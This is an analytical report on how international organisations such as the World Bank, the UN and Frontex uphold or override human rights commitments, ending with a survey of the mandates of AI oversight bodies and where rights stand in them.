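World Bank officials told Alston that they had to compete with lenders that had no meaningful safeguards. Sardar Sarovar, the dam that led to the creation of the Inspection Panel, supports their case. In 1993 India gave up the rest of its World Bank loan for the project rather than meet the Bank's conditions, and it went on to finish the dam. In 2000, after the Panel had criticised a plan to resettle poor farmers in a traditionally Tibetan and Mongolian area of Qinghai, China likewise withdrew its loan request and said it would use its own money.

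India and China could fund their own projects. Poorer countries have fewer choices, though Chinese loans have given them more than they used to have. The economist Diego Hernandez studied World Bank loans to 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, and reported in 2017 that the Bank attached significantly fewer conditions when China was also assisting the country. This suggests that the Bank responds to competition. But his study covered general loan conditions, such as economic reforms, rather than safeguards, so it does not establish that safeguards drive borrowers away.

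A 2019 study of Africa by Chris Humphrey and Katharina Michaelowa found little sign that governments generally borrowed less from the World Bank or the African Development Bank as Chinese lending grew. One likely reason is that the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries lends on easier terms than Chinese state banks usually offer. Companies may also struggle to avoid IFC's standards by borrowing elsewhere, because more than a hundred commercial banks have adopted the Equator Principles, which are based on those standards. However, the Equator Principles have no equivalent of CAO.

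The objection is strongest for large countries with money of their own, and for projects where the World Bank's share is small. For most other borrowers, it is a reason to make the procedures quicker and cheaper, as many of them have asked, but a poor reason to drop the protections.

### The Cambodian microfinance decision

In June 2026 the Board overruled CAO in a dispute about what IFC's safeguard policy covers. IFC had invested in six Cambodian institutions that make small loans. Borrowers complained in 2022 of heavy debts, intimidation and lost land. CAO published its investigation on 24 June. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026), CAO found that IFC had failed in its obligations to protect poor and vulnerable people, to ensure that the lenders had adequate grievance procedures, and to prevent harm to Indigenous Peoples and their lands.

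IFC replied that the policies CAO cited did not apply to microfinance and that the investigation was therefore outside CAO's remit, according to the investigative journalists' network ICIJ (2026). The Board agreed with IFC that no policy had been breached. In a statement published by IFC (2026), the Board nevertheless accepted that the 18 complainants had suffered harm and promised them help, including loan restructuring and deferred repayments.

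The Board then told CAO to suspend its ongoing cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. CAO's notice of the decision, published on 6 July (CAO 2026), listed ten related cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda.

IFC's policy covers environmental and social risks, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these include the way a lender treats its customers. But the Board put that question off until the policy's next revision, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that IFC had not breached the policy. CAO's finding on indigenous land also did not obviously depend on the answer. It is less certain whether this was an override, because the Board mentioned in its statement the 1.3 billion adults without a bank account whom microfinance could reach, but did not say that this aim outweighed the complaints.

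CAO's policy kept the Board from judging the merits when an investigation began but did not prevent it from rejecting the findings at the end. Ferretti (2026), in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, linked her departure to the Board's decision. She had already planned to step down in mid-2026, when her five-year term ended, but her resignation made the disagreement public.

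### One complaint body for the whole group

Two weeks before the microfinance decision, the boards approved a merger of the Panel, the World Bank's mediation office and CAO. According to the World Bank (2026), the new body will report to the boards, independently of management, and will mediate, investigate and advise. The Bank promised that the merger would not weaken existing protections and that "no active or pending cases will be affected". Four weeks later the Board suspended the microfinance cases. That was a separate decision, but the distinction may have made little difference to the complainants in Rwanda.

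The practical case for merging is that some projects now involve several complaint bodies with different rules. Three of them, including the African Development Bank's, jointly handled one dispute over the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon. But the Task Force found no crisis in the existing bodies and acknowledged that a merger might not be urgent. The boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's policy, and the main question is which existing body's powers it will inherit.

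Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), written by a campaigner at the German group Urgewald, objects that the boards published the Task Force's final report only after voting. It also quotes the law professor Danny Bradlow, who argues that the investigators can be truly independent only if the Board appoints them, they report only to the Board, and management has no say in their work. After the Cambodian case, these conditions look necessary but insufficient, since CAO already reported to the Board and the Board rejected its findings.

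Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Panel, has also been acting head of CAO since 2 August (CAO, 2026). CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026) opened the search for a permanent head of the merged body the next day, and more than 50 civil society groups had already asked for a role in the selection. For now, the old rules apply outside microfinance. CAO can decide for itself to investigate an IFC-financed mine, while the Panel needs the Board's permission to investigate a road financed by the World Bank.

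## When human rights commitments hold: evidence across organisations

Protests over the Narmada dam embarrassed the World Bank, and the US Congress also made American funding for the Bank conditional on reform. The Bank then tightened its safeguards and created the Inspection Panel. Other organisations have adopted human rights protections under quite different kinds of pressure. *Protecting the individual from international authority*, a 2017 book edited by the political scientists Monika Heupel and Michael Zürn, compares ten cases. *International organisations and human rights* (Heupel, Hirschmann and Zürn, 2017) summarises the results.

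### Ten cases and four routes

They argue that an organisation can violate people's rights when it uses its power on them directly, for example by freezing bank accounts or detaining suspects. If critics expose the violations and find allies, the organisation loses legitimacy and adopts protections to win it back. The researchers used documents and 70 interviews to look for this sequence in UN and EU sanctions, UN and NATO peacekeeping, and World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending. They found it in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, the EU had seen critics attack the UN over its trade embargoes and changed its own rules before anyone complained.

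Heupel and her co-authors selected ten cases in which the organisation ended up with some protection. The cases can therefore show how organisations came to adopt protections, but not how often organisations under similar pressure adopted none. The researchers acknowledge this and try to limit the problem by comparing the cases in pairs, such as the UN and NATO on the treatment of detainees.

They also scored each set of protections, as it stood in 2012, from 0 to 2. Six of the twelve criteria concern prevention, such as how binding and precise the rules are, and six concern complaints, such as whether victims can complain themselves and whether an independent body decides. A score above 1 counts as comprehensive, and one between 0.5 and 1 as limited.

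| Main source of pressure | Cases and scores |
|---|---|
| Courts | EU sanctions, fair procedure for listed people (1.84); UN sanctions, the same (1.42) |
| Parliaments | World Bank lending (1.71); NATO, trafficking and sexual exploitation (0.92) |
| Campaigners, middle-sized states and weaker offices inside the organisation | UN peacekeeping, sexual exploitation (1.73); UN peacekeeping, detainees (1.21); UN trade embargoes (0.84); IMF lending (0.67); NATO, detainees (0.63) |
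| Another organisation's experience | EU trade embargoes (0.75) |

Courts have the best record, but their two cases concern the same right and largely the same European court, so they are closer to one success than two. Courts also tend to act only on rights they are used to enforcing. UN sanctions scored 1.42 on fair procedure for suspects but only 0.84 on protecting civilians from embargoes, although the embargo on Iraq contributed to far more suffering than the list of suspects did.

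Parliaments were more willing to be strict when the rules bound someone else. Heupel and colleagues point out that the World Bank's safeguards bound its staff and borrowers, and so placed little burden on the United States. The United States promoted weaker rules at NATO, where they would bind American soldiers. Campaigns led to comprehensive protection in two of five cases, both in UN peacekeeping. The researchers attribute this to a secretariat that identified with human rights and was open to outside advice. They did not find such a secretariat at NATO or the IMF.

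The scores measure rules rather than behaviour. In 2012, the UN's rules on sexual exploitation by its own peacekeepers had the second-highest score in the study. In 2014, children in the Central African Republic told UN staff that French soldiers, who were not under UN command, had sexually abused them. UN offices passed the allegations from one to another, and in December 2015 an independent panel called the response a gross institutional failure.

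Heupel and colleagues think the trend towards protection will probably continue. By their count, 15 of the 20 best-known international organisations had adopted some human rights rules, and the exceptions included the WTO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But they warn that China and other rising powers were pressing the World Bank to dilute its safeguards. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl are less optimistic. In *Which Post-Westphalia?* (2015), they argue that organisations can also use their growing authority in authoritarian ways, so more international power need not lead to more protection.

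### Kadi and the UN sanctions list

The clearest example of a court changing an organisation's behaviour concerns the UN Security Council's list of people it associates with Al-Qaida. All UN member states must freeze listed people's assets and refuse them entry. In the early 2000s, people on the list had no right to know the allegations against them, and no independent body could hear an appeal. A committee of the Council's 15 members ran the list by consensus, so any one of them could keep a name on it.

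The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. No court could hear a case against the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets in Europe. The lower EU court ruled against him in 2005. It reasoned from Article 103 of the UN Charter that obligations to the Council prevailed, and that it could test the sanctions only against peremptory norms.

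In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that every EU regulation must respect the fundamental rights in EU law, even one that carries out a Security Council decision. The EU had shown Kadi none of the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him but left it in force for up to three months, to give the EU time to correct its procedure. It did not rule on the Security Council's resolution and so avoided a direct conflict with Article 103.

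After the judgment, European governments' own courts might stop them from freezing assets on the Council's word alone, but refusing to freeze the assets would breach their duties to the UN. Governments that wanted the sanctions to work now had their own reason to want a fairer procedure, because a terrorism list that Europe could not enforce would be much less useful.

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out the arguments. In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson recommend removal, and provided that the name would then come off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agreed to keep it or one of them referred the case to the Council. A permanent member could still use its veto, but it would have to do so in the Council and on a particular case.

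The court's judgment was only one of the causes. A group of states had been campaigning for reform, and in June 2008, about two months before the judgment, the Council agreed to publish summaries of its reasons. Kadi's case was pending by then, so the prospect that he would win may have had some effect before the court ruled.

Malanjum's *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024) reported that the committee had decided 102 cases after a full review, granting 71 requests and denying 31. The approvals took 66 people and 28 companies or other entities off the list. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) announced another removal in June 2025.

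The success rate of 70 per cent shows that the review has consequences, which most complaint bodies cannot claim. It does not measure how many listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now. Someone who has left a terrorist group can therefore succeed even if the original listing was sound. People with weak cases may also be less likely to apply.

The procedure also depends on governments sharing what they know. In the two cases that ended during the six months Malanjum covered, seven states did not reply to the Ombudsperson. No new petitions arrived in that period, which he thought might be partly because few listed people knew about the office. He was also still asking states to make the office more independent. In June 2024 the Council renewed the mandate for three years, but only for this list, so people on the UN's other sanctions lists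 cannot use the Ombudsperson.

The UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after an Ombudsperson's review. The following year the European Court of Justice ruled for him again, because the EU had put him back on its own list without evidence to support the allegations. The court also found that the UN procedure, despite its improvements, did not provide effective judicial protection.

### Does condemnation cost a government money?

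The World Bank faced no comparable court, and its founding treaty required it to ignore politics. If it still lent less to governments that the UN had condemned, that would suggest a human rights finding can affect an organisation with no human rights mandate. *The Cost of Shame* (Lebovic and Voeten, 2009) tested this by comparing aid to countries condemned in resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights with aid to countries that were not. The Commission, which the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006, was made up of member states.

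A condemnation was associated with a sizeable fall in multilateral aid, especially from the World Bank, but with no clear change in total bilateral aid, which governments give directly. Lebovic and Voeten argue that governments often have little incentive to punish violators on their own, even if they support doing so in principle. A donor may want to keep a military base or an export market in the violating country. At the World Bank, governments share the decision and the blame, and a UN resolution gives them a reason to cut aid that does not look like one country's hostility.

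This complicates the Bank's account of its own neutrality. The Commission held its last full session in 2005, before Roberto Dañino's opinion, when the Bank's lawyers still treated political rights as normally outside its remit. Yet the Bank's lending appears to have followed the judgments of the Commission, a political body, on those rights.

The evidence that the condemnation itself caused the fall in lending is weaker. The Commission tended to condemn governments during their worst periods, when war or economic collapse might have reduced lending anyway. Researchers can control for some of this, but not for everything a loan officer knows about a country. The Commission was also selective. It never adopted a resolution condemning China, so any financial penalty fell on governments with fewer allies.

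An average for bilateral aid can also hide changes in who receives it. *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021) finds that after criticism in the Human Rights Council, Western donors sent more aid through non-governmental organisations, particularly when the media covered the criticism, but did not reduce aid to the government. This may be a sensible way to avoid hurting the population, but the leaders who committed the abuses lose very little. Lower World Bank lending has the opposite problem, because the population can lose services such as a clinic when a loan is cancelled. Neither study shows that repression declined afterwards.

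### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

A human rights mandate did not prevent two of the UN's worst failures. In early 2009 the Sri Lankan army surrounded the last territory held by the Tamil Tigers, a separatist armed group, with hundreds of thousands of civilians trapped inside. The UN had withdrawn its international staff from the area in September 2008, after the government said it could not guarantee their safety. UN staff in the capital still compiled casualty figures from contacts in the war zone, and the figures indicated that government fire was killing most of the civilians.

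The UN's country leadership did not publish the figures, arguing that they were not reliable enough. In March 2009 Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, released an estimate that as many as 2,800 civilians had died since January, although some senior colleagues wanted her to soften the statement. A UN panel concluded in 2011 that it could not rule out a final toll of up to 40,000.

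Charles Petrie, a former UN official, led an internal review that reported in November 2012. He described a "culture of trade-offs", in which staff kept quiet about the government's violations because they saw silence as the only way to keep humanitarian access. This was an override, since the staff knew about the violations but put access ahead of speaking out. Their reasoning had some basis, because food convoys did need the government's permission. But the government restricted the convoys anyway, so the UN gained little from its silence.

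Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon responded in 2013 with an initiative called Human Rights Up Front. It was meant to make human rights the responsibility of all UN staff and to assure those who spoke up that headquarters would support them. Myanmar tested the initiative in August 2017, when its army began an operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

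In 2019 Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, reported on what the UN had done in Myanmar since 2010. Some UN officials had favoured quiet diplomacy and development projects, while others wanted public criticism. Headquarters never settled the disagreement, so each group followed its own approach. Rosenthal called the failure systemic and did not single out a person or office. He also noted that a divided Security Council had given the UN little support.

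Myanmar is better described as a case of sidelining than of override, because nobody with authority over the whole UN chose between the two approaches. Human Rights Up Front encouraged staff but had no rule requiring that choice. A resident coordinator, the UN's senior official in a country, still needed the government's cooperation for development work.

### Frontex and the duty to leave

The EU's border agency, Frontex, pays for border operations and sends guards to work alongside national forces. Since a reform in 2011, EU law has required its executive director to suspend or end an operation if human rights violations are serious or likely to persist. The same reform created a Fundamental Rights Officer, who monitors operations and advises the director. Since 2019, the director has had to consult the officer before making such a decision.

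Frontex first suspended an operation in a member state on human rights grounds in January 2021, when it stopped its border work in Hungary. A month earlier, the European Court of Justice had ruled that Hungary was unlawfully forcing migrants back across the Serbian border, a practice human rights groups had documented for years. In 2023, Hungary was still the only country where Frontex had halted border operations on human rights grounds.

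The obvious comparison is Greece, where journalists and human rights groups have collected extensive evidence that Greek forces push migrants back to sea, which Greece denies. *Le Monde* reported in 2023 that the Fundamental Rights Officer had recommended suspending operations there, but Frontex stayed. Its managers have argued that the agency can do more to prevent violations by staying. That may be true if its staff report what they see. But investigators from the EU's anti-fraud office found evidence that Frontex had moved a surveillance plane away from the Aegean in 2020 so that it would not record incidents. Fabrice Leggeri, the director at the time, resigned in April 2022 after the investigation.

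The rule leaves the director to judge whether violations are serious or likely to persist. National border authorities hold most of the seats on the agency's management board, so a director who found such violations would be accusing one of his own supervisors. In Hungary's case, the court had already made the accusation. Lebovic and Voeten explain World Bank lending in a similar way, arguing that an outside finding spares the organisation some of the political difficulty of making its own.

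### Five conditions compared

Several circumstances recur across these organisations and the earlier cases, and the table rates ten cases on five of them. Outside enforcement means that a court or similar body that the organisation did not control could impose consequences on it. Donor leverage means that funders used money to support the human rights commitment. Victims were visible if outsiders could identify them and the harm in time to affect the decision. Published measures are public figures or findings on whether the organisation kept its commitment. An easy way to comply is one that would not have required giving up much of the dominant objective.

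| Case | Outside enforcement | Donor leverage | Visible victims | Published measures | Cheap way to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN terrorism list | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Protection mostly held |
| World Bank safeguards in the 1990s | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rules adopted, remedies uneven |
| Patents and medicines | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Better access where governments acted |
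| Bio-CLIMA | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Fund withdrew before paying |
| IFC's coal plant at Mundra | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Complaints unresolved |
| Frontex | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Suspension in Hungary only |
| UNODC in Iran | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Police aid continued |
| Messok Dja | No | No | No | No | Partly | Abuse, then closure |
| UN in Sri Lanka | No | No | Partly | No | No | Failed |
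| UN in Myanmar | No | No | Yes | No | No | Failed |

The explanation that best fits the results is that human rights commitments hold when complying with them means giving up little. This was true of all four of the more successful cases, and not clearly true of any of the other six. The Security Council could review individual names and keep its sanctions list. Governments could license a medicine without leaving the patent system. Complying early in a project also means giving up less. The Green Climate Fund could end Bio-CLIMA without losing anything it had already built, whereas IFC's borrower at Mundra had a working power station.

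In three of the four successful cases, someone outside the secretariat could also withhold something it needed: enforcement in Europe, American funding or an unpaid grant. In the fourth, on medicines, governments could use their freedom under the patent rules at home without waiting for an organisation to act. The power to withhold something also helps explain why Frontex acted in Hungary but not in Greece, although a single suspension is weak evidence.

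Visible victims seem to help people start a campaign but do not determine its outcome, even when much of the world is watching, as it was when the Rohingya crossed into Bangladesh. Published findings do not guarantee a remedy either. CAO documented the problems at Mundra for more than a decade without obtaining one. Such findings can still give a court, parliament or donor something to act on.

These patterns are suggestions for further research rather than results. The ten cases were not chosen at random. They are well known because someone complained, sued or ordered an inquiry, whereas an agency that quietly refuses to equip an abusive police force leaves little for outsiders to study. Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which can combine in 32 ways even if each is rated only yes or no, and many here are rated "partly". The ratings also rely on hindsight,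 which particularly affects those for cost, because a compromise that worked tends to look like a small sacrifice afterwards.

A better test would examine every operation of a single agency over several years, including those nobody complained about. Researchers would rate the conditions from documents written at the time, before looking at what the agency did. Frontex would be a good candidate because its staff file reports on serious incidents in many countries under the same rules. However, the missing plane over the Aegean shows that those reports would be incomplete.

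## What existing AI oversight bodies are asked to do, and where rights stand

AI oversight bodies are too new to be tested the way Frontex could be. The oldest date from 2023, and most have not yet had to choose publicly between human rights and another aim. The main evidence is therefore their founding texts, which set out each body's purpose and powers. They usually also say who funds the body and whether outsiders can complain. Some of these texts are easier to change than others. In Britain and the United States, ministers rewrote the mandates of the national institutes within two years.

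### Two United Nations forums

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts for three years and write one summary report a year. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days.

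The resolution lists seven topics for the Dialogue, including human rights and human oversight of AI that complies with international law. All seven come under the broader aim of helping AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. The panel's task is to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. That is broad enough to cover discrimination or police surveillance, although the resolution does not tell the panel to study either. Neither body may address military AI.

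Neither body can inspect a company or hear a complaint. The Secretary-General has to staff them from existing resources, and the resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. An AI company could therefore help pay for the panel. The General Assembly can reconsider both bodies in its session that starts in September 2027.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In July the United Nations (2026) published the panel's preliminary report. In its summary, the panel promises an assessment without undue optimism or pessimism.

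### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, produced the one AI treaty that puts human rights first. The treaty's purpose is to make activities involving AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join must assess and reduce risks to rights, make remedies available and consider banning uses they find incompatible with rights.

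The treaty has large exceptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Security services must still respect the human rights law that already binds their government. But if a service's AI system wrongly flags someone as a threat, the treaty's duties to document the system and help people challenge its decisions may not apply, and secrecy already makes such errors hard to discover.

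Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's own duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine declared it would do the second, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. During the negotiations, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, criticised the draft as largely declarative.

CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention* counted 18 signatories in December 2025, and Armenia and Albania signed in 2026. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*,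 which includes signatures up to mid-June 2026, gives no date of entry into force.

Once the treaty applies, governments will report to a conference of the parties. The Council of Europe will fund the conference's work from its budget, with contributions from parties that are not Council members. Individuals cannot complain to the conference. They will have to use national courts and authorities, although people in the Council's 46 member states can still take a human rights case to the European Court of Human Rights.

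### The EU's AI Office

The first article of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out a mixed mandate. The Act is meant to improve the single market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. The market comes first partly because the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to harmonise rules for trade between its members.

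The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, and makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

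National authorities enforce most of this. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on those models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require changes or a withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU budget pays for the Office, so it does not rely on grants from the companies it supervises.

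The duties on most high-risk systems were due to start on the same day. In July 2026 an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. The Commission had argued that companies could not know how to comply because the technical standards were late. That was a fair reason for some delay, since the duties would have protected few people under those conditions. But more than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package, which also affected data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

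As a result, in December 2026 the Office can fine a company for neglecting the systemic risks of a powerful model, but software that ranks job applicants does not have to meet the Act's rules on biased data until December 2027. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer. The amendment also strengthened one protection by banning AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

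Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the EU AI Act, but for general-purpose models, the Act gives a formal right to complain to the AI Office only to companies that build products on them. A scientific panel can also alert the Office to a dangerous model. A person defamed by a chatbot can write to the Office, but has no right under the Act to make it investigate.

How much the Office does for rights will depend heavily on what counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by following the July 2025 code of practice, which lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's first draft also listed large-scale discrimination. In the final version, signatories must consider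 risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but can conclude that there are none.

Civil society groups objected to that change. The Act gives the drafters some support, because it defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and even a simple program can discriminate. Still, a company that follows the code will test every powerful model for help with weapons but may never test one for discrimination. The Office is also supposed to promote European AI, and has units for innovation and robotics alongside those for regulation and safety. The Minerals Management Service similarly both promoted and regulated offshore drilling.

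### How two governments changed their institutes' mandates

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. The paper that introduced the institute described planned tests for societal harms, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

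Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, described security as its focus from the start. They were right that weapons and hacking had always been central, but in its 2023 paper the government had also promised work on discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on AI and society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias out. He also thought it was unclear who would now deal with the harms the government had promised to address.

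The government could answer that Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, and that few other bodies can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. That division of work is reasonable if those regulators get similar access to the models. The institute has no legal power to demand access. Companies grant it voluntarily and might be less willing if the tests could lead to discrimination claims.

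The American institute started in the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, while the companies it studies spend billions. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to its research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. The instructions had previously encouraged research on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, but now called for reducing "ideological bias" and supporting economic competitiveness. One researcher who worked with the institute warned anonymously that discriminatory algorithms could go unchecked.

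Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and international competition, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. He justified the changes by saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

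That reason is partly a claim about rights, since censorship violates freedom of expression. However, the center applied the concern selectively. Testing DeepSeek's models for propaganda fitted the new mandate because the propaganda was foreign, and in September 2025 the center reported that the Chinese company's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did.

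The multitask model doesn't explain either change well. Researchers can measure discrimination fairly easily, for instance by giving a model the same job application under different names, and ministers dropped or demoted this work openly, for political reasons. This counts as an override only if the earlier plans were commitments, and the British paper comes closer to a commitment than the American instructions do. In both countries, a minister could make the change by announcement because no statute defined the institute's purpose.

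### The White House accord and the channel with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the process.

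The accord's stated aim is to give companies, customers and the public greater confidence that advanced AI is safe. It lists cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems without authorization, but not privacy, discrimination or surveillance. American laws on those last three subjects still apply to the signatories, but the new auditors have no instruction to examine these subjects.

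The accord is voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, as seems likely, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those under the Clean Development Mechanism. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The signatories left open the possibility of governments later turning the four layers into law, and a legislature that did so could add rights to the auditors' task.

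Four days earlier, after a summit in Washington, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes almost identical passages from the two governments' statements, and neither passage mentions human rights.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The report gives no date or result for the round of talks due that month.

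The omission of rights matters less here than it would in a body with inspectors, because two rival governments could easily lose the channel by adding a subject on which they accuse each other. But other agreements could adopt its definition of an incident. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had in mind agents that break into computer systems, accidents that shut down a hospital, and deliberate attacks. A surveillance system that picks out members of an ethnic minority, as its operators intended, would not fit any of these examples.

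### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC, a European standards project in China, later put the number at 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 include Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, as well as Belarus, Iran and Myanmar. The agreement sets no conditions for membership.

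Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address risks while promoting safe and ethical AI. Its functions include training, matching suppliers with users, and aligning rules and technical standards. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Human rights are not among the purposes or functions he lists.

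Human rights could still enter indirectly. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights, and a member could argue that ethical AI has to respect them. The same list of principles includes respect for state sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, which another member could cite in reply. The Council, made up of member states, would decide between the two arguments. Neither the Council nor the Secretariat, the only other organ, is a complaint body.

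The Council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 37 states ratified, 17 could carry a decision at a meeting of 25. The organisation can start with only three ratifications, in which case two states could carry a decision. Magliveras thinks one would be enough, but one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes.

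Michael Caster of the free expression group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to make China's approach to AI seem normal. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he describes that approach as a model of state control that human rights law barely restrains. He thinks training officials and setting standards may matter more than declarations. In the same collection, Veronika Blablová argues that WAICO mostly brings together help that China already gives to individual countries. She says it could make AI safer if it led to more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

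Both predictions were made when the organisation had barely begun. Caster's is a good reason to watch what the training courses teach. But for a government with few computers or engineers, the offer of equipment and training may matter far more than the wording on sovereignty, and the UN's AI bodies have little equipment or training to give.

### Likely dominant objectives

The last column of the table is inference, because several of these bodies have hardly any record of spending, hiring or measuring results. It is based mainly on each body's powers and on who can change its instructions.

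| Body or agreement | Powers | Funding | Who can complain | Where human rights stand | Likely dominant objective (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Reports and discussion | Existing UN resources, public donations | Nobody | One of seven topics for the Dialogue | Development and access to AI |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties on governments, which report to a conference | Council of Europe budget, other parties | Individuals, but only at home | The main purpose, except in national security and defence | Human rights |
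| EU AI Office | Tests, orders and fines for general-purpose models | EU budget | Companies that build on a model | A stated aim beside the single market | A working single market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and voluntary tests | UK government | Nobody | Bias and free speech outside its focus since 2025 | National security |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Guidance and voluntary tests | US government | Nobody | No stated role | National security and competitiveness |
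| White House accord | None over companies that break it | Companies, presumably | Nobody | Not among the listed risks | Rapid development with public confidence |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and incident reports | Both governments | Nobody | Not mentioned | Avoiding a crisis between the two |
| WAICO | Training, projects and common standards | Members, approved donors, project income | Nobody | Only through the UN Charter and "ethical" AI | Access to AI, and Chinese influence |

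The inference is strongest for the British and American institutes, because their governments had to choose and announced their choice. It is also fairly safe for the Council of Europe convention, though governments that put rights first in writing have been slow to ratify it. None of the international bodies can enter a laboratory, and an agency that could has so far only been proposed.

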